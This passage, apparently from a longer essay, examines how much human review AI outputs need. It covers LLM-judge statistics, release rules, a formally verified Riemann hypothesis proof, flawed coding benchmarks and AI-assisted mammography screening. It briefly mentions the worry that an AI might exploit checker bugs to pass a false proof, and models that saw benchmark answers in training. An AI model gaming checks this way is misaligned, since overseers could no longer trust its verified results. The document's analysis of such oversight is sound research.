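The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 5.8%. But the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all the outputs, which suggests that the sample had more defects than usual by chance. The correction accounts for this and cuts the margin of error from about 1.4 percentage points to under 0.8. The margin shrinks because people and the judge usually agree, so the difference between their verdicts varies less than the verdicts themselves.

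With a weak judge, the same subtraction makes the estimate less precise. For the judge that wrongly flags 15% of good outputs, the margin of error would grow to 2.3 points. A refined version of the method multiplies the adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data; the best weight for this judge is about 0.18. With enough labels, the refined version is at least as precise as the human labels alone.

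How much work the judge saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. A correlation of 0 means that the judge's verdicts are no help in predicting people's, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. The judge accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in human verdicts, so people need to measure only the rest. When machine verdicts are plentiful, each human label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones:

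| Correlation ρ | Value of each label, 1/(1 − ρ²) | Labels needed instead of 1,825 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1,369 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 931 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 347 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 36 |

Grading more outputs by machine can't reduce the number of human labels needed below these figures. The figure in the last row is too low, because a sample of 36 would contain only about two defective outputs. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each group being compared, and considers a judge worth using once ρ² reaches about 0.4. Below 0.2, the judge is hardly worth using.

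A judge can seem reasonably accurate and still fall short of that standard. When 5% of outputs are defective, the judge with the 15% false alarm rate has a ρ of only 0.31, so it reduces the number of labels needed by 10%. The better judge has a ρ of 0.85 and reduces the number by 73%.

The labelled outputs must be a random sample, so expert verdicts on outputs the judge flagged as doubtful can't simply replace them. Examples used to improve the judge's instructions don't count either, because the judge will probably do better on those than on new outputs.

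An automated grader's scores can still need correcting with human labels when the grader agrees well with people. Arawjo had a panel of six models score 860 student essays on four topics. The panel's agreement with human raters was substantial by the usual convention, but its scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). Correcting the panel's scores with 30 human labels per topic removed the false finding.

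### A judge no better than the AI it grades

Suppose a judge marks a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right 84% of the time. A model that gave the same answers as the judge, including the mistakes, would score 100%, while a perfect model would score 84%. A judge could therefore score a better model below a worse one whenever a company releases a model better than any available judge.

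Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how far human labels and clever statistics can rescue such a judge. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of labels by more than half. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each output is either good or defective, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict.
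- People label a random sample, and their labels are correct.
- The correction method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average, and treats the judge as a black box.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are good.

Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can beat the weighted correction described above. They then complete the proof with a short argument that ρ² can't exceed one half.

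Suppose 5 outputs in 100 are defective. The judge is no more accurate than the model, so it makes at least 5 mistakes. If it catches 3 of the defects, it misses 2, so at least 3 of its mistakes must be false alarms. In general, it raises at least as many false alarms as it catches defects, so no more than half of the outputs it flags are defective. Because it is also right at least half the time, no more than half of the outputs it passes are defective.

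In a group where a share q of the outputs is defective, the variance of the human verdicts is q(1 − q), which is at least q/2 when q is at most one half. The variance that remains, averaged over the flagged and passed outputs, is therefore at least half the overall defect rate. Without the judge, the variance was slightly less than the defect rate, so the judge removes at most half of it.

When 5% of outputs are defective, the better judge from the earlier example is right 98.6% of the time and the AI 95%, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply and the judge saves 73% of the labels. If the AI improves until only 0.5% of outputs are defective, it becomes more accurate than the judge and the limit applies. The judge then saves only 28% of the labels, although its detection and false alarm rates haven't changed.

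Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in labels on several real tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each label was worth less than two ordinary ones unless a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. This held even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B, and the saving was often far below the limit. GPT-4's verdicts on the chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues collected never doubled the value of a label either. Letting a judge report probabilities instead of yes or no helped a little, but not enough to pass the limit for models as good as the judge. These models are old, but the theorem concerns the gap between judge and model, and better models don't necessarily widen that gap.

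A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more human judgments. If it makes a fifth as many mistakes, the limit rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10. A company might have such a judge if it uses a large model to grade a small one, or if checking the work is much easier than doing it.

The theorem is also about measuring a model's average quality, not screening its outputs. The judge that catches 3 defects and raises 3 false alarms per 100 outputs is of limited use for measurement, but it would still stop 60% of the defects while sending people only 6 of every 100 outputs. The theorem also does not make the number of human labels depend on how many outputs there are.

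### Planning the labels

An office has to decide how many labels to collect before it knows what they will show. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats this as a two-stage design, in which a judge rates everything and people rate a random part of it. Suppose the office would need n* human ratings without a judge. If the judge rates N outputs and people rate a share π of them, the office gets the same precision when:

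N/n* = 1 + (1 − ρ²)(1 − π)/π

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, people need to rate 65. If it rates 400, they need to rate about 93. However many the judge rates, people must rate at least n*(1 − ρ²), or 60.

Kim also suggests collecting more labels where the judge is less reliable. In another example, half of 1,000 outputs are of a kind where ρ² is 0.8 and half are of a kind where it is 0.3. The plan that needs the fewest labels uses 94, with 33 on the first kind and 61 on the second. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101, so the gain is small. An error in ρ² matters more, because the office has to estimate it from a pilot study and will collect too few labels if the estimate is too high.

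Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get better estimates from a small number of labels by restricting the judge's two error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. They estimate the defect rate and both error rates together within that range. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9%. Applying the method separately to outputs where the judge was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. But if the range is wrong, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how much data the office collects. A mistake about the false alarm rate does the most damage when defects are rare.

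Often an office only needs to know whether the defect rate is acceptable. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, propose a procedure that chooses whether to ask the AI, a person or both about each output, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In simulations it cost up to 39% less than using only AI or only people, whichever was cheaper. The savings nearly disappeared when human review was very cheap or very expensive.

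### When more verdicts don't help

Some of an LLM judge's biases can't be detected from its verdicts alone, however many it gives. If a judge compares answers in pairs and keeps choosing the longer one, the longer answers may be better, or the judge may be biased toward length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone can't show which explanation is right.

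In the model, the chance that an answer wins depends on its quality plus c times its length, where c is the judge's length bias. If c falls by δ and each answer's quality rises by δ times its length, the predicted results stay the same. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons therefore added no information about c. Programs meant to remove length bias rely on an assumption about how length and quality are related, and they make the results worse when good answers tend to be longer.

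One way to deal with bias in an automated grader is to have people judge some of the answers. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ten or more trusted labels were enough to decide whether a correction would help, and no correction was wrongly approved. The other way is to show the grader a short and a long version of the same content, so that any preference must come from the length. This requires no human judgments of quality, but someone has to suspect the bias first and be able to produce both versions.

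### Deciding which answers to release

A company may want to release some answers without human review, as long as few of them are wrong. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied how many expert labels this would require. They used 8,495 questions about financial reports. One model (GPT-5.4-mini) answered each question, and a stronger one (GPT-6 Luna) scored the answer and suggested improvements, for up to ten rounds.

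A release rule sets the lowest score that counts as a pass and the number of attempts allowed. Anything that doesn't pass goes to a person. Before using a rule, the company labels a sample of the answers the rule would release. It approves the rule only if the sample contains few enough errors to make a true error rate of 5% or more implausible. Because the company compares many rules, each has to meet a stricter standard than it would alone. The company then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If the tasks don't change, the method has at least a 90% chance of choosing a rule that keeps errors to 5% or less of released answers.

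| Expert labels | Questions answered without human review | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |

These are averages over 30 repetitions. With 1,000 labels, the method usually approved nothing and sent every question to a person. With 5,000, it nearly always approved the same rule, which released an answer only if it got a perfect score within ten attempts. The AI was the same in every row, so the extra labels only gave the company enough evidence to use it.

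A company that skipped the labels and trusted high scores would do worse, though sometimes only slightly. A rule that released an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 covered 77% of the questions, with an error rate of 5.7%. A company that could accept a 6% error rate might find that rule good enough, but it would need labels to know the error rate.

Most of the 5,000 labels were used to test rules that failed. Answers seldom got a perfect score, so at most about one label in eight concerned the rule that the method finally chose. By my calculation, a company testing only that rule would usually need about 200 labels. The labels came from the test's answer key, which Cho and Sun corrected with help from an AI coding agent and their own checks, rather than from fresh expert judgments.

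Cho and Sun prove that the number of labels must grow with the inverse square of the margin between the rule's error rate and the limit. In their simulations, a rule with an error rate five percentage points below the limit needed 600 labels, and a rule one point below it needed 16,300. More AI output cannot replace these labels, because it shows only how often answers pass, not how often they are right. On the hardest 1,676 questions, 800 labels were not enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit.

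People need to provide the labels only once, no matter how many questions arrive later. But they would still have to answer the other 76% of the questions, and that work would grow with volume.

### When something changes

Human labels collected last year may not show how well an automated judge agrees with people now. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for cases where an unchanged judge agrees less with people because users, company rules or the mix of cases have changed. The judge can also change, for example when its provider updates the model without notice.

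*Who Drifted* (2026) recommends detecting the second problem by regularly running the judge on a fixed set of human-labeled outputs. Because the outputs and labels stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the judge. This requires no new labels, but it can't show whether an unchanged judge grades new kinds of output less accurately. To check that, people have to label recent outputs.

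Netflix uses an LLM judge to check short explanations of why a viewer might like a film or series. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the system being judged wrote hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. The team started with about 900 labelled examples. Each week, at least three people rated each of about 300 more, with extra attention to new titles. If the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, the team would retrain it.

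That never happened during the five-week main test. The human raters still found problems that did not show up in the agreement figures, such as comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. Some of these problems called for changes to the written standards, and measuring agreement with the old standards would not have revealed that.

This is good evidence for premise (C), because 300 explanations a week would be about as informative if Netflix produced ten times as many. But it comes from one narrow task over a short period, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how the system would handle changes over years.

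More varied work needs many more labels. Suppose the company with 40 kinds of output has a judge with a ρ of 0.7 for each, and changes models every three months. Measuring every defect rate to within one percentage point after each change takes 931 × 40 × 4, or about 149,000 labels a year. At half an hour each, that is full-time work for about 37 people, while reading everything would take 625.

Those 37 people could still do the job if the company produced a million outputs a day, so premise (C) holds as long as the tasks stay the same. They could not keep up if the company found 30% more uses for AI every year, because the labelling would grow at the same rate.

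## Outputs a program can check completely

Some work needs neither human labels nor an LLM judge, because a small program can decide whether the output is correct. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Reading it at 500 lines an hour would take 34,000 hours, or 17 working years. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

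### How a proof checker works

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic. Suppose one line establishes that no even number above 2 is prime, another establishes that 10 is an even number above 2, and a third concludes that 10 is not prime. To check the third line, a program substitutes 10 into the first, confirms that the second meets its condition exactly, and accepts the conclusion. If the second line had been about 12, the program would have rejected the proof. The program doesn't need to judge whether a step is useful or work out what comes next, so it can be small. Lean's official checker is called the kernel.

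A computer can check millions of such steps very quickly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker verified the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80 threads. Premise (A) of the counterargument, that machine checks take little computation, holds here.

A checker can still have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, once AI had become good at looking for them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The usual protection is to run several checkers by different programmers, in the hope that they don't all have the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche,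 with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false proof. Alpöge's proof passed con-leche, Lean's kernel and several others.

### What people still had to read

A valid proof can prove the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about?
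2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in the checker?

Programs can settle the last three questions, but a person has to answer the first. For the Riemann hypothesis and the four related theorems in the release, that means reading about twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through clause by clause. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes and returns complex numbers. In words, the Lean version is that every input where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of ½, unless the input is a negative even number or 1.

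The exception for 1 shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, assigns it one, about −0.977. If the value had been 0, a statement without the exception would have been false only because of that assigned value. David Loeffler, who built the definition with Michael Stoll, left out the exception at first, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put the statement into Mathlib, so experts had gone over it well before anyone had a proof.

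People also need to check the axioms, the claims a proof assumes. Anyone can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in Lean in a couple of lines by declaring it an axiom. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compiled all 175,187 files, had the kernel check them again, and ran a second, independently written checker on the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems use. None of these checks found an error.

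Rubinstein and Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their checks, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped write. That would be a serious weakness if an LLM were judging the proof, but it matters much less here because the verdicts come from fixed programs that anyone can run. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file.

On November 25 another group at Anthropic released a rewritten proof that also passed Rubinstein's checks. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original 17 million. The text of the five statements is identical in both versions, so a reader has the same twenty lines to inspect in either case. The two versions use different editions of Mathlib, and Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent. With respect to length, premise (C) holds about as well as it could.

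### Many theorems, many statements

The human work grows with the number of theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that the code compiled could easily be misled. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. A month after the release, nobody had systematically worked through the four questions for many of the papers, although Buzzard had no reason to think the papers would fail.

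Statements that are too strong usually cause less trouble than statements that are too weak. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, so no proof of it will compile and somebody will notice. A version that covered only cubes would be true and far easier to prove. Every checker would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would see that most of the theorem was missing.

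Reading the statement can also be a big job when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. These are Buzzard's figures, except for the Riemann hypothesis, with times at 500 lines an hour:

| Theorem | Lines to read beyond Mathlib | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems | About 20 | A few minutes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 | 11 hours |
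| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 | Over 20 hours |

The definitions for the classification come from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the theorem. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that the AI proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against some mistakes, because a definition that left out a real group would make the theorem false and unprovable. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

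A certified proof may also leave mathematicians without an explanation. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Mathematicians who only need to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true can use the result today, but they may have to wait to apply the proof's ideas to other problems.

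### What software tests leave out

Most software has tests instead of proofs. To test a program that sorts lists, a developer might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass. More tests would catch this program, but no number of tests can cover every possible list. A formal specification can cover them all by requiring that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. If it omits the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

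Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the benchmark that Monperrus cites, has 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the AI has to fix a problem, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the tasks.

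In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that wasn't in the problem description. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

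The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones its model found hard. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models had also seen the answers in training, which helped them pass even the faulty tests. High scores were therefore weaker evidence of coding ability than they seemed.

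These tests had already been inspected in 2024, when three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove this kind of fault. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for a review led by AI agents.

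### Code that passes but isn't ready

Even sound tests cover only part of what a project requires of new code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' own developers. METR reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. Of those four, one had a fault in its main function, all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation and formatting. METR estimated that fixing the four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a person needed to do a typical task from scratch.

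That is a tiny sample, and METR's staff did the judging. But four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified later reviewed 296 AI-written changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one, with similar results. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged. Some of their objections were about style, but they also found changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

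Both results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so the gap may be smaller now. More recent evidence suggests it hasn't closed. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written changes that projects had merged. The odds that one needed a later fix were 1.62 times the odds for human-written changes in the same projects. The same agent wrote about 70% of those fixes, so people didn't have to do much of the extra work.

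One response is to write down more of what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition in which more than 20 open-source developers set tasks from their own projects. Each task has tests and a rubric that covers things like style and whether the change stays within its purpose. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. Such a change scores zero, however good the rest of it is.

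Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on version 2.0 at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. These scores are weighted averages over the criteria, so 45.5% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes.

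The developers spent more than 40 hours on each of the first version's 150 tasks, or more than 6,000 hours in all. Automated checking had shifted their work from reading code to deciding what good code must do. That effort is worthwhile for a benchmark because Cognition can reuse the criteria on every new model, whereas an ordinary project needs each change only once.

Suppose a specification takes S hours to write and check, and saves L hours of reading on each of n outputs. It saves time overall only if:

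S < n × L

If a specification takes 40 hours to write and reading one change takes half an hour, the specification saves time only if it covers more than 80 changes. With the Riemann hypothesis, there was only one output, but reading it would have taken 34,000 hours and the specification took little time to write. Specifications therefore save time when outputs are very long or when many outputs have to meet the same requirements. A project's rules on formatting and documentation apply to every change, so a program could catch many of the faults METR found. But each change usually has a new purpose, so a specification of that purpose would cover only one change.

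Program translations are a useful exception. When Sumner had Claude translate Bun, the old program already defined what the new one should do, although its tests didn't cover all of that behavior.

### How much work people can specify

*The Novelty Bottleneck* places outputs on a scale of checkability, with proofs near one end and standard reports near the other. A lawyer could write a program to confirm that every case cited in a memo exists, but nobody knows how to write one that decides whether the memo gives good advice. LLM judges can grade such work, but they make the errors and need the upkeep described earlier.

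AI may also be improving faster at work that programs can check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR suggested one likely reason in 2025: developers increasingly train models with automatic scoring, which works only where a program can give the score. If that is right, the counterargument is strongest where AI is most capable, and AI would make more mistakes in the work that people still have to read.

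In mathematics, the boundary between work a program can check completely and work it can't has moved very quickly. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the proof completed a list of 100 theorems that people had been formalising for 20 years.

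Ordinary researchers can now do this too. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. This avoids much of the trouble with OpenAI's 722 papers, because each author knows what the theorem should be and has only a few statements to read. Similar tools exist for software. Velvet, released in October 2025 according to the timeline on Lean's website, verifies ordinary step-by-step programs.

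So far, though, most of this progress is in writing proofs, and writing them faster doesn't show whether a specification captures what people want. An AI can also draft the specification, but someone then has to read it. Software teams may find this harder than mathematicians do. Mathematicians have usually agreed on the theorem before anyone formalises it, while a customer may not know what a program should do in an unusual case until the case comes up.

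Even in mathematics, some of the people who know Lean best want to slow down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal in their title but are deeply concerned by calls to reach it as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort is more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Unchecked definitions are one way this could happen. If a shared library contains a subtly wrong definition, every later theorem that uses it will be about the wrong thing, even though the proofs still pass the checker.

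## Sharing the checking between people and machines

A company can combine human and machine checking by having an automated grader check every output and send people only the ones it flags, as Monperrus recommends for code.

Suppose a company's AI produces a million outputs and 1% of them are defective. A grader that catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs will flag 9,500 defective outputs and 49,500 good ones. Only 16% of these 59,000 flagged outputs are defective, and another 500 defective outputs go out unnoticed. At three minutes per output, people need 2,950 hours to check the flagged ones, compared with 50,000 hours to check all of them.

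### What the workload depends on

Write p for the defect rate, d for the grader's detection rate and f for its false alarm rate. With Naito's V for volume and L for the time per check, the human work is:

hours = V × L × (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table changes one number at a time:

| Change | Outputs flagged | Flags that are real defects | Hours of human checking | Defects the grader misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
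| None | 59,000 | 16% | 2,950 | 500 |
| Detection rate rises to 99% | 59,400 | 17% | 2,970 | 100 |
| False alarm rate falls to 1% | 19,400 | 49% | 970 | 500 |
| Defect rate falls to 0.1% | 50,900 | 2% | 2,545 | 50 |
| Defect rate rises to 5% | 95,000 | 50% | 4,750 | 2,500 |
| Volume doubles | 118,000 | 16% | 5,900 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate matters most because good outputs outnumber defective ones 99 to 1. If a more accurate AI produces a tenth as many defects, the hours people spend checking fall by only 14%, because most of the flags were false alarms anyway. Checking time for each defective output then rises from 19 minutes to about two hours and 40 minutes.

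The work of checking the flags still grows in proportion to volume. If volume grew 30% a year, checking them would take as long in eleven years as reading everything takes now.

A second grader could recheck the flags, so people see only the outputs both graders flag. If it has the same error rates as the first grader and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the flags drop to about 35,000 and the time people spend checking drops to about 1,760 hours. But the second grader also clears some real defects, so the number missed rises from 500 to about 740.

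These figures hold only if people recognise every defect in the flagged pile. If they catch only 80%, they release another 1,900 defects, nearly four times as many as the first grader missed. But people may miss a smaller share of the defects in the pile than they would among all the outputs, because defects are more common in the pile. If they missed 30% of defects among all the outputs but only 16% in the pile, roughly as in Wolfe and colleagues' baggage experiments, they would find 7,000 defects by reading everything and about 8,000 by reading only the pile. Baggage images are a poor stand-in for contracts, but it is possible that people would catch more defects by reading 6% of the outputs than by reading all of them.

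The 500 defects the grader misses are among the 941,000 outputs that passed. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, people would have to check about 5,600 of those outputs at random, which would take 280 hours.

### How much people still have to read

The share that people need to read can be far higher than 6%. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured this share for six kinds of document work in regulated finance, such as extracting the terms of a fund or checking names against a reference list. Four AI models did the work in three set-ups. Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would start with the answers the AI was least confident about and stop once at most 1% of all answers would still be wrong. Ahuja chose the stopping point using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

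| Set-up | Share a person must read | Tests in which errors stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The AI just does the task | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| It also cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| It then rechecks its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The 100% in the first row is a result of the method. Without stated confidence, the reviewer has no basis for deciding what to read first, though a real office could use a separate grader to set the order.

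The set-up with self-checking failed four tests and the one without it failed three, so they hardly differ, although Ahuja describes the self-checking set-up as the only one that fails to keep errors within the limit. The 44% is still suspiciously low, because even someone who knew where the errors were, but had to follow the AI's stated confidence, would have needed to read 47% of the self-checked answers on average. Reviewers probably stopped too early.

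People had to read so much because the AI's confidence was a weak guide to whether its answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For summaries of real fund documents, the figure was 52%. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Every model extracted fund terms without error, but the models got only 80% of the answers right when reconciling a closing balance with a list of transactions.

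This is a small study by one person, and most of its documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones. Ahuja also reports that one answer in the answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for answering correctly and a third appeared perfect because it made the same mistake. Even if the 49% is accurate, halving the reading is only a one-time gain.

Many companies already combine the two kinds of checking. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed developers of AI agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among respondents whose agents were in use or in a pilot, 74% used human checks, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Respondents could also pick several answers, so the result doesn't support the paper's summary that 74%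 "depend primarily on human evaluation".

In the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge also used people. The judge scored its confidence in each response, experts reviewed those with low scores, and the teams also checked a random sample of the rest. This sampling gives them a chance to catch defects that the judge confidently passes. The teams also limited how much their agents did alone. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so that figure may be out of date.

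### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence that machine triage can relieve reviewers comes from medicine. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader.

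These are the main results. The workload comes from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, and the other figures from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
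| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and caught a larger share of the cancers, without more false alarms. The increase in detection was statistically significant (p = 0.031). As Medical Xpress (2023) noted of the first results, the trial counted readings but did not time them. If radiologists spent longer on each mammogram when reading alone, they saved less than 44% of their reading time.

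The last row covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose within about two years of a screening that missed them. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial's stated aim was to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result only just meets that aim. This is good reason to think that less reading did no serious harm, but it doesn't establish that AI prevented any interval cancers.

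The rise in the share detected also needs careful interpretation. Multiplying the published rates by group size suggests that screening found roughly 75 more cancers with AI, while only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, so AI would have brought their treatment forward. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise the detected share without helping anyone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

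### What made the trial work

In MASAI, radiologists still read every mammogram, and the AI determined only which ones got a second reading. It could therefore have saved at most about half of the work, and it saved nearly that much. A company that reads each output once has no second readings to cut, so to save time it would have to let a machine clear some outputs alone, which MASAI did not test. The ScreenTrustCAD trial came closer to testing that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%.

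The researchers could also find out later what everyone had missed, because most dangerous cancers eventually cause symptoms. A firm that reviews legal memos may never learn which of them gave bad advice. Even in medicine, finding out took nearly five years. The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026.

By then a newer version of the AI existed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, up from 87.1% for the version in the trial. The trial's result probably applies to the newer version too, since it would send more cancers to two readers. An office that switches to a new language model every few months, and uses it for new tasks, has less reason to expect old results to hold.

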